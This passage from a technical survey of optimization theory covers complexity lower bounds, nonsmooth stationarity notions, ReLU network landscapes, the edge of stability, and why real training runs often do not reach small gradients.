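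*Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) raised the exponent to 7/4 by replacing each coordinate with a block of coordinates. A signal enters at one end of a block and must pass through half of it, one coordinate per query, before it reaches the part that the non-convex term acts on. That term now depends on a weighted sum over many coordinates, which lets Zhou adjust the Hessian constant separately from L. The construction has about √ρΔ/ε^(3/2) blocks, and each takes about √L/(ρε)^(1/4) queries, the same two factors as in the accelerated methods.

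Zhou made little progress on the problem in 2019. He returned to it in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which found the block construction. In October, *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the bound to randomised algorithms. An automated research system did nearly all the work. The proof has to handle algorithms that examine later blocks before the signal reaches them. Zhang and colleagues repeat each eigenvalue of a block many times, so that examining the block early reveals almost nothing about the random direction in which the signal will arrive. Zhou and colleagues also proved a randomised bound with the same exponent in October.

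The exponent for gradient methods is therefore known when d is large. Zhou's theorem also shows that smoothness beyond the third derivatives cannot improve it past 5/3. However, because of its explicit constants, the theorem applies only when ε is below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ if L = ρ = Δ = 1, so it gives no useful minimum number of steps at ε = 10⁻³.

### Noisy gradients

For noisy gradients, the lower bound uses the same kind of chain but makes each coordinate harder to discover. In *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019), a query reveals the next coordinate only with a small probability q. When it does, the gradient estimate multiplies the true derivative by 1/q, which makes the estimate correct on average. The true derivative is about ε, so the variance is about ε²/q. If the noise has variance σ², q can be as small as ε²/σ², so each coordinate takes about σ²/ε² queries to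 discover. Multiplying by the LΔ/ε² coordinates gives LΔσ²/ε⁴, the rate that SGD achieves.

The exponent falls to 3 under mean-squared smoothness. This assumption requires that gradients computed from the same random example at two points differ, in root mean square, by at most a constant times the distance between the points. An algorithm can then keep an old gradient estimate and add the change in gradient measured on a few examples. The shorter the step, the less noise there is in that change. This technique, called variance reduction, achieves a rate of ε⁻³, which is also optimal.

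Fang, Lin and Zhang proved in 2019 that SGD itself needs about ε^(−7/2) gradient estimates, rather than ε⁻⁴, if the Hessian is Lipschitz and the noise is spread widely enough over all directions. Noise from the data isn't spread widely enough at type-II saddles, so the algorithm would have to add extra noise there.

### The extra cost of second-order points

Every approximate second-order stationary point is also ε-stationary, so the lower bounds apply to finding one as well. Most of the upper bounds carry over at little extra cost:

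- Cubic regularisation needs no extra steps, because a step that ends at a point with an eigenvalue below −(3/2)√(ρε) must also be longer than √(ε/ρ). It therefore lowers the loss by the same minimum amount.
- The ε^(−7/4) rate gains a factor of log(d/(δε)), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For a million weights, δ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻³, this factor is about 25.
- Perturbed gradient descent keeps the ε⁻² rate and perturbed SGD the ε⁻⁴ rate, up to powers of logarithms, under the conditions of Jin and colleagues.
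- Fang, Lin and Zhang's ε^(−7/2) rate already applies to second-order points.

He and Jiang's step-size schedule does not carry over in this way, because it is deterministic and Dragomir and colleagues' lower bound for escaping saddles applies to it.

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Most of these rates require a finite L, which network losses lack when their weights are unbounded. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proposed a weaker assumption, after observing in language-model training that the local smoothness constant rises with the length of the gradient. A loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

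‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖)‖w − w′‖

whenever w and w′ are at most 1/L₁ apart. The function eʷ has no finite L on the whole line, but it meets this condition with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 2.

The step count hardly changes if the step size adapts to the gradient. With step size 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖), the argument behind the descent lemma shows that each step from a point where the gradient is longer than ε lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2(L₀ + L₁ε)). The number of such steps is therefore at most

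2L₀Δ/ε² + 2L₁Δ/ε.

With L₀ = L₁ = Δ = 1 and ε = 10⁻³, the second term adds 2,000 steps to the first term's 2 million. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Stochastic (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liang and Luo, 2026) proves that no method can improve on this sum by more than a constant factor. Gradient descent with a fixed step size does worse, because its step count must include a term proportional to L₁Δ/ε².

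Noise of variance σ² multiplies both terms by about 1 + σ²/ε². Liang and Luo show that SGD achieves this rate if it averages the gradient over a batch of examples and divides that average by its own length. They also allow heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance. If we assume only that the noise's length raised to the power 1.5 has a finite average, the rate worsens from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻⁵.

Variance reduction on a finite training set does not benefit in the same way. Liang and Luo prove that if each example's loss is known only to be (L₀, L₁)-smooth, methods that process one example at a time have no finite worst-case bound independent of d.

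The weaker assumption also fails for some very simple networks. In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero along the curve of minima vw = 1, but the curvature across the curve is 2(v² + w²), which grows without limit, so no finite L₀ and L₁ satisfy the condition.

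## What can be guaranteed when the loss is not smooth

The step counts in the last two sections require the gradient to change gradually. The loss of a ReLU network can have a kink wherever a unit's incoming weights are perpendicular to a training input, and no finite L or ρ holds in any region that contains a kink.

The function |x| has the simplest kink, with slope −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right. Gradient descent from x = 0.03 with step size 0.1 goes to −0.07, then back to 0.03, and so on forever. The first step raises the loss from 0.03 to 0.07, which the descent lemma rules out for a smooth loss and a small enough step. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, x converges to 0, but the slope still has absolute value 1 everywhere except at 0, so the size of the gradient no longer shows whether training is close to a minimum.

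Theorems about non-smooth losses usually assume only a bound G on the slope, so that |f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ G‖w − w′‖. A loss with this property has a gradient almost everywhere. ReLU networks have a finite G if their weights stay bounded.

### Clarke and directional stationarity

The loss has no gradient at a kink, so the definition of a stationary point has to change. Clarke's definition replaces the gradient at a point w with a set containing all limits of gradients at points approaching w, and all weighted averages of those limits. The point w is Clarke stationary if this set contains the zero vector, and ε-stationary if it contains a vector of length at most ε. Directional stationarity instead requires that the loss has no downward slope in any direction from w.

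Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, compare Clarke and directional stationarity on |x| and −|x|. Both functions have slopes of −1 and 1 around 0, which average to zero, so 0 is Clarke stationary for both. But −|x| decreases on both sides of 0, so 0 is directionally stationary only for |x|. Every local minimum is directionally stationary, and every directionally stationary point is Clarke stationary.

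The same difference appears in a network with a single ReLU unit, with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v. For one training example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(v·max(w, 0) − 1)². At w = 0 the loss is ½ for every v. The slope with respect to w is 0 to the left of these points and approaches −v from the right, so they are all Clarke stationary.

| Point | Loss as w increases from 0 | Directionally stationary | Local minimum |
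|---|---|---|---|
| v = −1, w = 0 | rises | yes | yes |
| v = 0, w = 0 | stays at ½ | yes | no |
| v = 1, w = 0 | falls | no | no |

Many theorems avoid the difference by assuming that the loss is Clarke regular, meaning that the slope in each direction equals the largest slope that any vector in Clarke's set gives in that direction. For example, |x| is regular but −|x| is not. The two kinds of stationary point coincide on a regular loss. Tian and So (2023) point out in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* that the losses of ReLU networks are generally not regular. The single-unit network's loss is not regular at v = 1, w = 0, where the slope to the right is −1 but a vector in Clarke's set gives a slope of 0.

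### Why no algorithm can guarantee a small gradient

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* that no algorithm seeing only losses and gradients at the points it queries can guarantee an ε-stationary point within any finite number of steps. Their proof uses functions of just one weight. Every query returns a loss of 0 and a slope of G. After any finite number of queries, many zigzag functions with slopes G and −G fit all the answers, and their only ε-stationary points are the corners.

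For example, if the queries were at 0 and 1, one such zigzag has corners at −0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and another has corners at −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two functions, and no point is a corner of both. Choosing points at random doesn't help, since the algorithm still succeeds with probability at most ½ on at least one of them.

In this example each query is within 0.1 of a minimum of the first zigzag, but Shamir (2020), in *Can We Find Near-Approximately-Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions?*, showed that even getting close to an ε-stationary point cannot be guaranteed in general. He starts from the distance to the origin, ‖x‖, and cuts a narrow channel that leads from near the origin to a flat region, which contains all the ε-stationary points. In high dimensions the channel and the flat region occupy a tiny fraction of the space, and everywhere else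 the function gives no information about the channel's direction.

An algorithm could still find the channel by querying very close to the origin. Shamir ruled this out for deterministic algorithms and for those that move only along combinations of gradients they have already seen. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2021) extended the result to all algorithms that use local information, including randomised ones. Its construction replaces the distance function in one coordinate with a function whose slope is large except at a single point, which the algorithm is unlikely to approach. With probability at least 1 − CTe^(−cd), the first T points all stay at least a distance c from every c-stationary point, where c and C are fixed constants. The number of steps needed to reliably get closer than that therefore grows exponentially with the dimension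 d, as it does for a grid search.

One could also smooth the loss first by averaging it over random perturbations of length at most p. In one dimension, this turns |x| into (x² + p²)/(2p) within p of the origin, so L = 1/p. In d dimensions, L can be as large as about G√d/p. With a million weights, G = 1 and p = 0.01, this is 100,000, compared with 100 in one dimension. For Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that increase raises the descent lemma's bound from 2 million steps to 2 billion. Kornowski and Shamir prove, under a mild assumption, that no smoothing method using a polynomial number of queries can improve on this L by more than logarithmic factors.

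### Goldstein stationarity

The gradient of the smoothed loss is an average of the original gradients within distance p. Zhang and colleagues use such averages to define approximate stationarity without smoothing the loss, building on Goldstein's 1977 work. A point is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ of it has length at most ε. At kinks, any vector in Clarke's set may serve as the gradient. For |x|, every point within δ of the minimum qualifies, because slopes of −1 and 1 average to zero.

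Their algorithm keeps an average m of the gradients it has seen near the current point:

1. If m is shorter than ε, stop and return the current point.
2. Otherwise, try a step of length δ in the direction opposite to m. If the loss falls by more than δ‖m‖/4, take the step and start a new average.
3. If it doesn't, choose a random point on the attempted step, compute the gradient there and mix it into m. Then return to the first step.

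The third step works because a move that hardly lowers the loss must pass through places where the slope along m is small or negative. Mixing in the gradient from a random point on that move shortens m on average, and about G²/ε² such gradients are enough to make it shorter than ε. Each successful move lowers the loss by at least δε/4, so at most 4Δ/(δε) can occur. Multiplying the two counts gives a bound of ΔG²/(δε³) gradients, up to constants and a logarithm, which does not depend on d. With G = Δ = 1, δ = ε = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the full bound is about 300 billion gradients.

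For noisy gradients, Zhang and colleagues needed a further factor of 1/ε in the number of gradient evaluations. *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion* (Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona, 2023) removed this factor using online learning. An online learner chooses each change to the weights, and the algorithm computes the gradient at a random point between the old and new weights. The expected change in the loss then equals the expected inner product of that gradient with the change in the weights, so the proof works without assuming smoothness.

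They divide the run into blocks of T steps, each step no longer than δ/T, so that the weights move at most δ within a block. If there are M steps in total, the length of a block's average gradient is, on average over the blocks and up to constants, at most

ΔT/(δM) + (G + σ)/√T.

Setting T = (G + σ)²/ε² makes the second term about ε. Setting M = Δ(G + σ)²/(δε³) then makes the first term about ε too, which gives the rate δ⁻¹ε⁻³ even with noise.

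Kornowski (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* that exact gradients don't allow a better rate. The proof covers methods that change only coordinates in which they have seen a nonzero derivative. It extends the chain functions used for smooth losses, with the coordinates divided into about 1/(δε) blocks of about 1/ε² each. A method discovers the coordinates of a block one at a time, and the next block stays hidden until more than 1/32 of those in the current block are nonzero. Until the method reaches the last block, every average of nearby gradients has length at least about ε.

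With δ = ε = 10⁻³ and all constants equal to 1, the rate is 10¹² gradients, whether or not they are noisy. On a smooth loss, SGD also needs about 10¹² gradients, but about 10⁶ are enough if they are exact. Researchers have analysed Adam using a looser definition, which allows more distant gradients in the average but adds a penalty. Kornowski also found the optimal rate for this definition.

The algorithm has to be randomised, because without randomness the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of weights, d. Ding and Yuan (2026) proved this in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*. For G = Δ = 1, δ = ½ and ε = ⅛, their lower bound is about 3.5^((d−2)/2) queries, or 5 × 10²⁶ for 100 weights. *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) also proves an exponential bound. On smooth losses, plain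 gradient descent reaches a small gradient without randomness.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't have the Goldstein guarantee, even with two weights. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (Tian and So, 2025) states that for any starting point, step size and number of steps T, there is a function made of flat pieces, with slope at most 6, on which none of the first T points is (0.25, 0.12)-Goldstein stationary.

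### What a Goldstein point does not guarantee

Opposite gradients can cancel even where the loss is steep everywhere. Shamir's example for δ = 1 is

f(x, y) = (2 + x) sin(πy/2).

The gradient is (1, 0) at the point (0, 1) and (−1, 0) at (0, −1). These two gradients average to zero, so the origin is Goldstein stationary with δ = 1 and ε = 0. But the gradient has length at least 1 everywhere within distance 1 of the origin, and length π at the origin itself. Moving from the origin to (0, −1) lowers the loss from 0 to −2. Rescaling the example produces the same problem for any δ. When L is finite, a small enough δ prevents it. Zhang and colleagues show that a point that is Goldstein stationary with δ = ε/(3L) and tolerance ε/3 has a gradient of length at most ε.

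A theorem about stationary points therefore need not hold at Goldstein points, but some of the proofs carry over. In his work on residual networks, Shamir multiplied the gradient by a direction D that depends on the last-layer weights w and the matrix V. The product is at least the network's excess loss over a given linear predictor. The gradients in a Goldstein average come from different points, but these lie within δ of each other's centre, so D and the loss vary little between them. If D changes by at most M times the distance moved, the excess loss at the centre is at most

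ε‖D‖ + (1 + M)Gδ.

This bound is about 0.05 when w, V and the linear predictor's weights all have length 1, with G = 1 and δ = ε = 0.01. It doesn't involve L or ρ, and the inner network can contain ReLU units. But G is finite only if the weights stay bounded, and M grows without limit as w approaches zero. Shamir's original proof uses curvature for points near w = 0, and a Goldstein average doesn't control curvature.

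### Local minima in the limit, but not in reasonable time

The theorem that gradient descent avoids strict saddles also has a counterpart for regular losses. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2021), in *Active manifolds, stratifications, and convergence to local minima in nonsmooth optimization*, study gradient descent with artificial noise and shrinking steps on a loss that is Lipschitz, regular and definable (a technical condition that almost all losses used in practice meet). They prove that after almost any linear function is subtracted from the loss, a run either diverges or converges to a local minimum.

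Davis and colleagues give the example |x| − y², which has a kink along the y-axis and a saddle at the origin. Gradient descent with a small step size η quickly brings x to within about η of zero, where it jumps from side to side. Meanwhile, each step multiplies y by 1 + 2η, so the iterates leave the saddle along the kink just as they would on the smooth function −y². Davis and colleagues prove that, near such a saddle, the point on the kink closest to the current iterate approximately follows gradient descent on the loss restricted to the kink, which is smooth.

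They conjecture that the theorem holds without regularity, as it must to cover ReLU networks in general. An earlier result they build on doesn't require regularity, but it shows only that every limit point is Clarke stationary. Clarke stationary points include points like v = 1, w = 0 in the single-unit network, where the loss still slopes downwards.

The theorem gives no bound on the number of steps, and Kornowski, Padmanabhan and Shamir (2024), in *On the Hardness of Meaningful Local Guarantees in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that no useful general bound exists. For any algorithm that uses local information, they construct a regular loss with G = 1 and Δ at most 2 on which every c-stationary point is a global minimum, where c is a constant of at least 0.01. With probability at least 1 − 2Te^(−d/36), where d is the number of weights, moving a distance of at most δ from each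 of the first T points can lower the loss by more than cδ, for every δ up to 1. With 1,000 weights, this holds for all of the first billion points with probability above 99.8%.

The construction is a regular version of the channel function. The algorithm's points stay far from the flat region, so the slope around them is never small. On a regular loss, following the slope downhill lowers the loss in proportion to the length of the path, which gives the decrease of cδ.

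The two theorems are compatible, because a run can converge to a local minimum after exponentially many steps. But the second shows that without a finite L, no theorem about the landscape can guarantee efficient training, even when the landscape is as ideal as this one. If the loss also had a finite L, gradient descent would find a global minimum within about 40,000L steps for c = 0.01, since the gradient is shorter than c only at a global minimum. A randomised algorithm can still find a Goldstein point on the same loss in a number of steps that doesn't depend on d, but when d is large, some short move from that point would almost certainly lower the loss substantially.

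Kornowski and colleagues note that polynomial bounds exist for weakly convex losses, which become convex when one adds a large enough multiple of ‖w‖². A single ReLU unit with a negative outgoing weight violates this condition. But the theorem does not show that training a ReLU network takes exponential time, because its hard functions are built against a particular algorithm and are not losses of networks.

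### Testing stationarity in ReLU networks

On a smooth loss, one gradient is enough to check for ε-stationarity, but with ReLU units the computed gradient can be wrong. The function max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Software for training networks usually treats the slope of a ReLU unit at 0 as 0, so the chain rule gives this function a slope of 0 at x = 0.

Tian and So (2025) show that checking a given point can be hard even for piecewise affine functions, which consist of flat pieces. Deciding whether a point is ε-stationary in Clarke's sense is NP-hard for every fixed ε below ½, and deciding whether it is a local minimum is co-NP-hard. Testing for exact Clarke stationarity is also NP-hard for the losses of convolutional networks. Ye shows that testing for Clarke stationarity stays hard even for shallow convolutional networks with few weights, under the same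 assumption about finding cliques as for local minima.

Networks with one hidden layer are easier to analyze. In 2023, Tian and So gave an efficiently checkable condition that is necessary and sufficient for the chain rule to give exactly Clarke's set. They also gave a test for points near a stationary point, because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. An exact test on |x| accepts only x = 0 and would reject x = 10⁻⁹. Their test first identifies the kinks on which the nearby stationary point lies, then moves the weights onto those kinks and tests the new point. It makes no errors if the original point is close enough to a stationary one and a further condition holds, but the required distance depends on the network and the data.

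### Escape neurons

A stationary point is not necessarily a local minimum. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units and squared loss on a finite training set, Wu and colleagues determine whether it is one by looking for what they call escape neurons. They use directional stationarity, which excludes points with a downward slope, because gradient descent doesn't stop at such points.

In a network with one output, an escape neuron is a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero, but for which a small change in the direction of its incoming weights would give the loss a nonzero slope with respect to the outgoing weight. (If the incoming weights are all zero, any small change counts.) Adjusting the incoming and outgoing weights together then lowers the loss. For example, at v = w = 0 in the single-unit network, increasing w to a small t gives the loss a slope of −t with respect to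 v, and increasing v to t as well lowers the loss by about t². At v = −1, w = 0, the unit is not an escape neuron because its outgoing weight is not zero, and the point is a local minimum with loss ½.

Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. If the network has one output, the converse also holds, so a local minimum has no escape neurons. With several outputs, a local minimum may have them, though Wu and colleagues argue that this is rare.

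They also prove that, in the one-output case, every stationary point that is not a local minimum has a direction along which the loss falls in proportion to the square of the distance moved. These saddles therefore resemble strict saddles of smooth losses, even when they lie on kinks. But the constant of proportionality can differ between saddles, and the theorem gives no lower bound on it, so the theorem doesn't limit how long gradient descent takes to escape. The theorem also covers only exact stationary points, so applying it to a finished run would first require finding the stationary point nearby, for example by moving the weights onto the right kinks, as Tian and So do.

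## Whether real training runs meet the assumptions

For any step size η, the descent lemma takes the form

f(w′) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(w)‖²,

which guarantees a decrease only if L is below 2/η. Whether it applies to a real run therefore depends on how strongly the loss curves along the path of training. In many networks the curvature climbs to this limit and stays there.

### The edge of stability

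Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, during full-batch gradient descent with step size η. The sharpness kept rising as long as it was below 2/η, for reasons they could not explain. Gradient descent on a quadratic diverges when the sharpness is above 2/η. For example, if the curvature is 20, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.8 when η = 0.09 but by −1.2 when η = 0.11, so the second run overshoots the minimum by more at each step.

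Networks behave like this quadratic only at first. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the oscillations grew for about 215 steps and the loss spiked. But the loss then resumed falling, though not at every step, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new limit of 300.

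A small enough step size avoids this regime but slows training. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with such a step size and 1,000 with a larger one. The slowdown can be far greater. When VGG, a convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The limit on the step size therefore fell from about 0.3 at the start of training to about 0.0009 at peak sharpness, so a value of L measured at the start is of little use.

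A theorem about all ε-stationary points remains true at the edge of stability, but the descent lemma no longer shows that training reaches one, because the decrease it guarantees per step is zero when L = 2/η. The theorem that gradient descent avoids strict saddles doesn't apply either, since even its extended version requires a step size below 2/L.

The problem is less severe in some settings. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks, so their results don't contradict the theorems about very wide ones. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the end of training. With SGD, it doesn't settle at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Momentum only changes the limit, which is 3.8/η for the standard (Polyak) form with momentum 0.9. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites later studies of the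 edge of stability for SGD, Adam and other methods.

### What a run at the edge minimises

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) models why these runs don't diverge. Suppose the weights oscillate by a distance s on either side of a point, along the direction of greatest curvature. The gradients on the two sides average to about

∇f + (s²/2)∇S,

where S is the sharpness. Large oscillations therefore push the weights towards flatter regions, where the oscillations shrink again. Gradient descent reduces the sharpness in bursts, whereas the central flow, a smooth path through the space of weights, applies the same average force continuously. In experiments the two stay close together.

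This model suggests a possible replacement for the descent lemma. When one direction is at the limit, the extra force exactly cancels the rise in sharpness, so the flow follows −∇f with its component along ∇S removed. Let P∇f be the part of the gradient that remains. The loss along the flow falls at rate ‖P∇f‖², so within time t there is a moment when ‖P∇f‖² is at most Δ/t. This guarantee covers only part of the gradient, so the flow can stop where the full gradient is large if the direction of steepest descent is also the one in which the sharpness rises fastest.

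*Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another continuous model, which also reproduces the loss spikes and how the sharpness oscillates around 2/η. It points out that the descent lemma fails in this regime even when the loss is convex.

### The loss settles but the gradient does not vanish

A training run might still reach a small gradient even if no proof guarantees it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on ImageNet with a standard schedule that divides the step size by 10 every 30 epochs (passes through the data). At each step size, the loss levelled off, but the gradient's length stayed roughly the same.

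Zhang and colleagues estimated the gradient from samples of about 160,000 images, because small samples exaggerate its length. In one check, the estimate fell from 2.68 on the smallest sample to 0.70 on the largest, and had almost stopped changing by then. Even a longer run of 300 epochs, with a constant step size of 0.01, made no clear progress after about the 50th epoch, and its gradient didn't approach zero. The kinks of ReLU units aren't the cause, since Transformer-XL, a language model that they describe as differentiable, behaved the same way.

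On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset that the network could fit almost perfectly, the gradient did go to zero. A small gradient is therefore a more plausible assumption for models that can fit all their training data. The models tested are small by current standards, but large language models also train on data they can't fit perfectly.

A guarantee for ε-stationary points is very weak when the gradient has length 0.7. If all the relevant weights have length 1, Shamir's bound for residual networks allows the loss to exceed that of a linear predictor by about 1.6 at ε = 0.7, compared with 0.022 at ε = 0.01.

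Noise can hold the gradient up even when the loss is flat. Let h be the curvature along a typical SGD step, and σ² the variance of the gradient estimate. On a quadratic, a step changes the loss on average by

−η‖∇f‖² + (η²h/2)(‖∇f‖² + σ²).

If the loss has levelled off, this sum is zero, which gives

‖∇f‖² = σ²ηh/(2 − ηh).

Without noise, a nonzero gradient requires h = 2/η, as at the edge of stability. With σ = 1, reducing the gradient's length to 0.01 requires ηh to be about 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues use a rougher version of this balance that omits the factor of ½, and they call the argument heuristic.

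In the ImageNet runs with constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, smaller steps led to larger gradients, more noise and greater sharpness. Reducing the step size would shrink the gradient if h and σ stayed fixed. The theorems treat L and σ as fixed properties of the problem, but in these runs they depend on the algorithm's settings.

The weaker (L₀, L₁) condition, which lets curvature grow with the gradient, doesn't remove this dependence. *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (2019) motivated the condition with an observation that supports its form but doesn't establish the inequality for all weights. If a full-batch run stays at the edge of stability while its gradient shrinks towards zero, L₀ must be at least about 2/η. A smaller step size then requires a larger L₀, until the steps are small enough for the run to avoid the edge.

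### Guarantees for averages over a run

Zhang and colleagues propose describing the end of training by a distribution of weights instead of a single point. The distribution is an invariant measure, meaning that a training step applied to weights drawn from it leaves the distribution unchanged. They illustrate this with the loss 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, for which L = 100. With step size 0.01, gradient descent converges to a stationary point. With step size 0.04, it ends up cycling among a few points. The average loss over the cycle settles, but the average gradient length doesn't go to zero.

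One theorem shows that, for networks trained by SGD with weight decay, the expected change in loss per step, averaged over n steps, shrinks as 1/√n. The proof shows that the weights stay in a bounded region, so the loss can't keep changing in one direction. It doesn't need the smoothness constants L and ρ. Without batch normalization, though, the initial weights must be small. For example, with weight decay 0.0001 and the other constants equal to 1, no initial weight matrix in a 12-layer network may stretch a vector by a factor of more than about 0.4. The theorem also doesn't establish how high the loss is when it stops changing.

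A full-batch run whose weights stay bounded also yields a Goldstein stationary point, the kind of point used for losses with kinks. With a constant step size η, the average of T successive gradients is exactly (w₀ − w_T)/(ηT). If the weights stay within δ of some centre, this average has length at most 2δ/(ηT). With δ = 1 and η = 0.01, this limit is 0.01 after 20,000 steps, however large the individual gradients are. Shamir's gradient bound also holds at such points, but with an error proportional to δ, so it is informative only if the oscillations are small.

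In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) also replace the final point with an average. They trained four VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. The weights moved through different regions, but the test accuracy settled into the same distribution. They prove that if replacing one training example hardly changes the long-run average loss on any example, then the average performance on new data is close to that on the training data. The proof doesn't require the weights to converge, but it assumes that the long-run average loss is the same from almost every starting point. It also doesn't show that the training loss is low.

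### Why the gradient can grow late in training

The measured gradient may increase in long runs. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of the run. A run on 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect.

The cause is an interaction between normalization layers, weight decay and the step-size schedule. If a normalization layer follows a layer with weights x, multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient g is perpendicular to x. An SGD step with weight decay λ then gives

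‖x′‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖x‖² + η²‖g‖².

Weight decay shrinks the weights and the gradient step lengthens them. When λη is small, the two effects balance at

‖g‖/‖x‖ = √(2λ/η).

With λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, the target ratio is about 0.045. If the schedule lowers η to 0.001, the target rises to 0.45. Near the end of training, the target grows too quickly for the actual ratio to match it, but the actual ratio still rises. Reducing λ in proportion to η keeps the target constant. Defazio's corrected version of Adam does this, and it removed most of the increase in the language model's gradient and lowered the model's loss. In an ImageNet run, the correction removed the final jump but not a slow upward drift, which remains unexplained.

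Defazio measured gradients on minibatches, where noise dominates, so these figures don't show the length of the full gradient. But the scaling argument affects any guarantee that uses a fixed ε. Multiplying the weights of a normalized layer by 100 divides their gradient by 100 and leaves the output unchanged. If every trainable layer is normalized, this scaling turns a point with a gradient of length 0.7 into an ε-stationary point for ε = 0.01 without improving the loss. Every function such a network can compute therefore appears at some ε-stationary point, so the guarantee is meaningful only if the weights are bounded.

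Including weight decay in the loss helps, because the gradient of the penalty grows with the weights. Even then, if ‖g‖‖x‖ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, rescaling the weights can reduce the length of the total gradient to √(2λ), about 0.014.

### Small gradients far from stationary points

Frye and colleagues explain why a search for stationary points can stop at a point that isn't stationary, in what they call a gradient-flat region. One way to search is to minimise ½‖∇f‖², whose gradient is H∇f, where H is the Hessian of f. This search stops wherever H∇f = 0, which includes stationary points but also points where a nonzero gradient lies in the kernel of H, the set of directions that H maps to zero. Newton's method, which looks for a step p with Hp = −∇f, has the same problem in the form usually used when H has zero eigenvalues.

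Their example is

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

Its only stationary point is (−3, 0). Some searches converge to (√2, 0), where the second derivative with respect to x is zero but the slope is about 3.3. Gradient descent would not stop there, so the problem affects the search methods, not ordinary training.

Frye and colleagues then ran a Newton-type method 100 times on a small network that learned to reproduce 4 × 4 pixel images. Only 14 runs reached a gradient shorter than 10⁻⁵, their threshold for a likely stationary point. Another 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and the other 58 met neither criterion. In one of the gradient-flat runs, the final gradient had length about 0.0045, which passes the test for ε = 0.01. It was shorter than any gradient they saw while training the network.

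Surveys in 2014 and 2017 used such searches and found that stationary points with a higher loss have a larger share of negative eigenvalues, which suggested that high-loss stationary points are mostly saddles. Frye and colleagues obtained a similar pattern from points that were mostly not stationary. The 2017 survey accepted points with gradients of length up to 0.001, and Frye and colleagues found many gradient-flat points in that range. On a linear network, where the stationary points are known exactly, the measured relation between loss and curvature was right with a strict gradient threshold but wrong with a loose one. The surveys' conclusion may still be true, but this evidence for it is weaker than it seemed.

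The few likely stationary points that Frye and colleagues found had the same loss as a network with every weight at zero. Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, found similar points by training with the exact Hessian. The network had 140 parameters and the target was 2 sin(4πx) for x from 0 to 1. In 9 of 10 runs, the trained network's output was zero everywhere, although Adam fitted the target without difficulty.

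At these points the last layer's weights are all zero, so changing the earlier layers has no effect on the output. The hidden units' outputs are orthogonal to the target, so changing the last layer doesn't lower the loss to first order. The gradient's norm is below 10⁻⁵, but the loss is 1, the same as for predicting zero. The Hessian in Rowan's example has both positive and negative eigenvalues, so the point is a saddle.

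Newton's method can converge to saddles as well as minima, because it solves for a zero gradient regardless of the loss's curvature. Rowan multiplied each Newton step by 0.05 and added 0.05 to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. In a direction with curvature −1, this step moves toward the saddle, multiplying the displacement from it by about 0.95, while gradient descent with step size 0.05 moves away, multiplying the displacement by 1.05. Rowan's method converges to a saddle only if no eigenvalue lies between −0.05 and 0, because it moves away from the saddle in those directions. The negative eigenvalues at these saddles are therefore no higher than −0.05, so a curvature test at ε = 10⁻⁵ would reject the saddles if ρ is below about 250.

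The same failure occurred in 4 of 5 runs with sinusoidal units and in all 5 runs in which the network had to solve a differential equation. These problems are all small, but they show that a network can completely fail to learn even when the gradient is very small, and that whether this happens depends on the algorithm.

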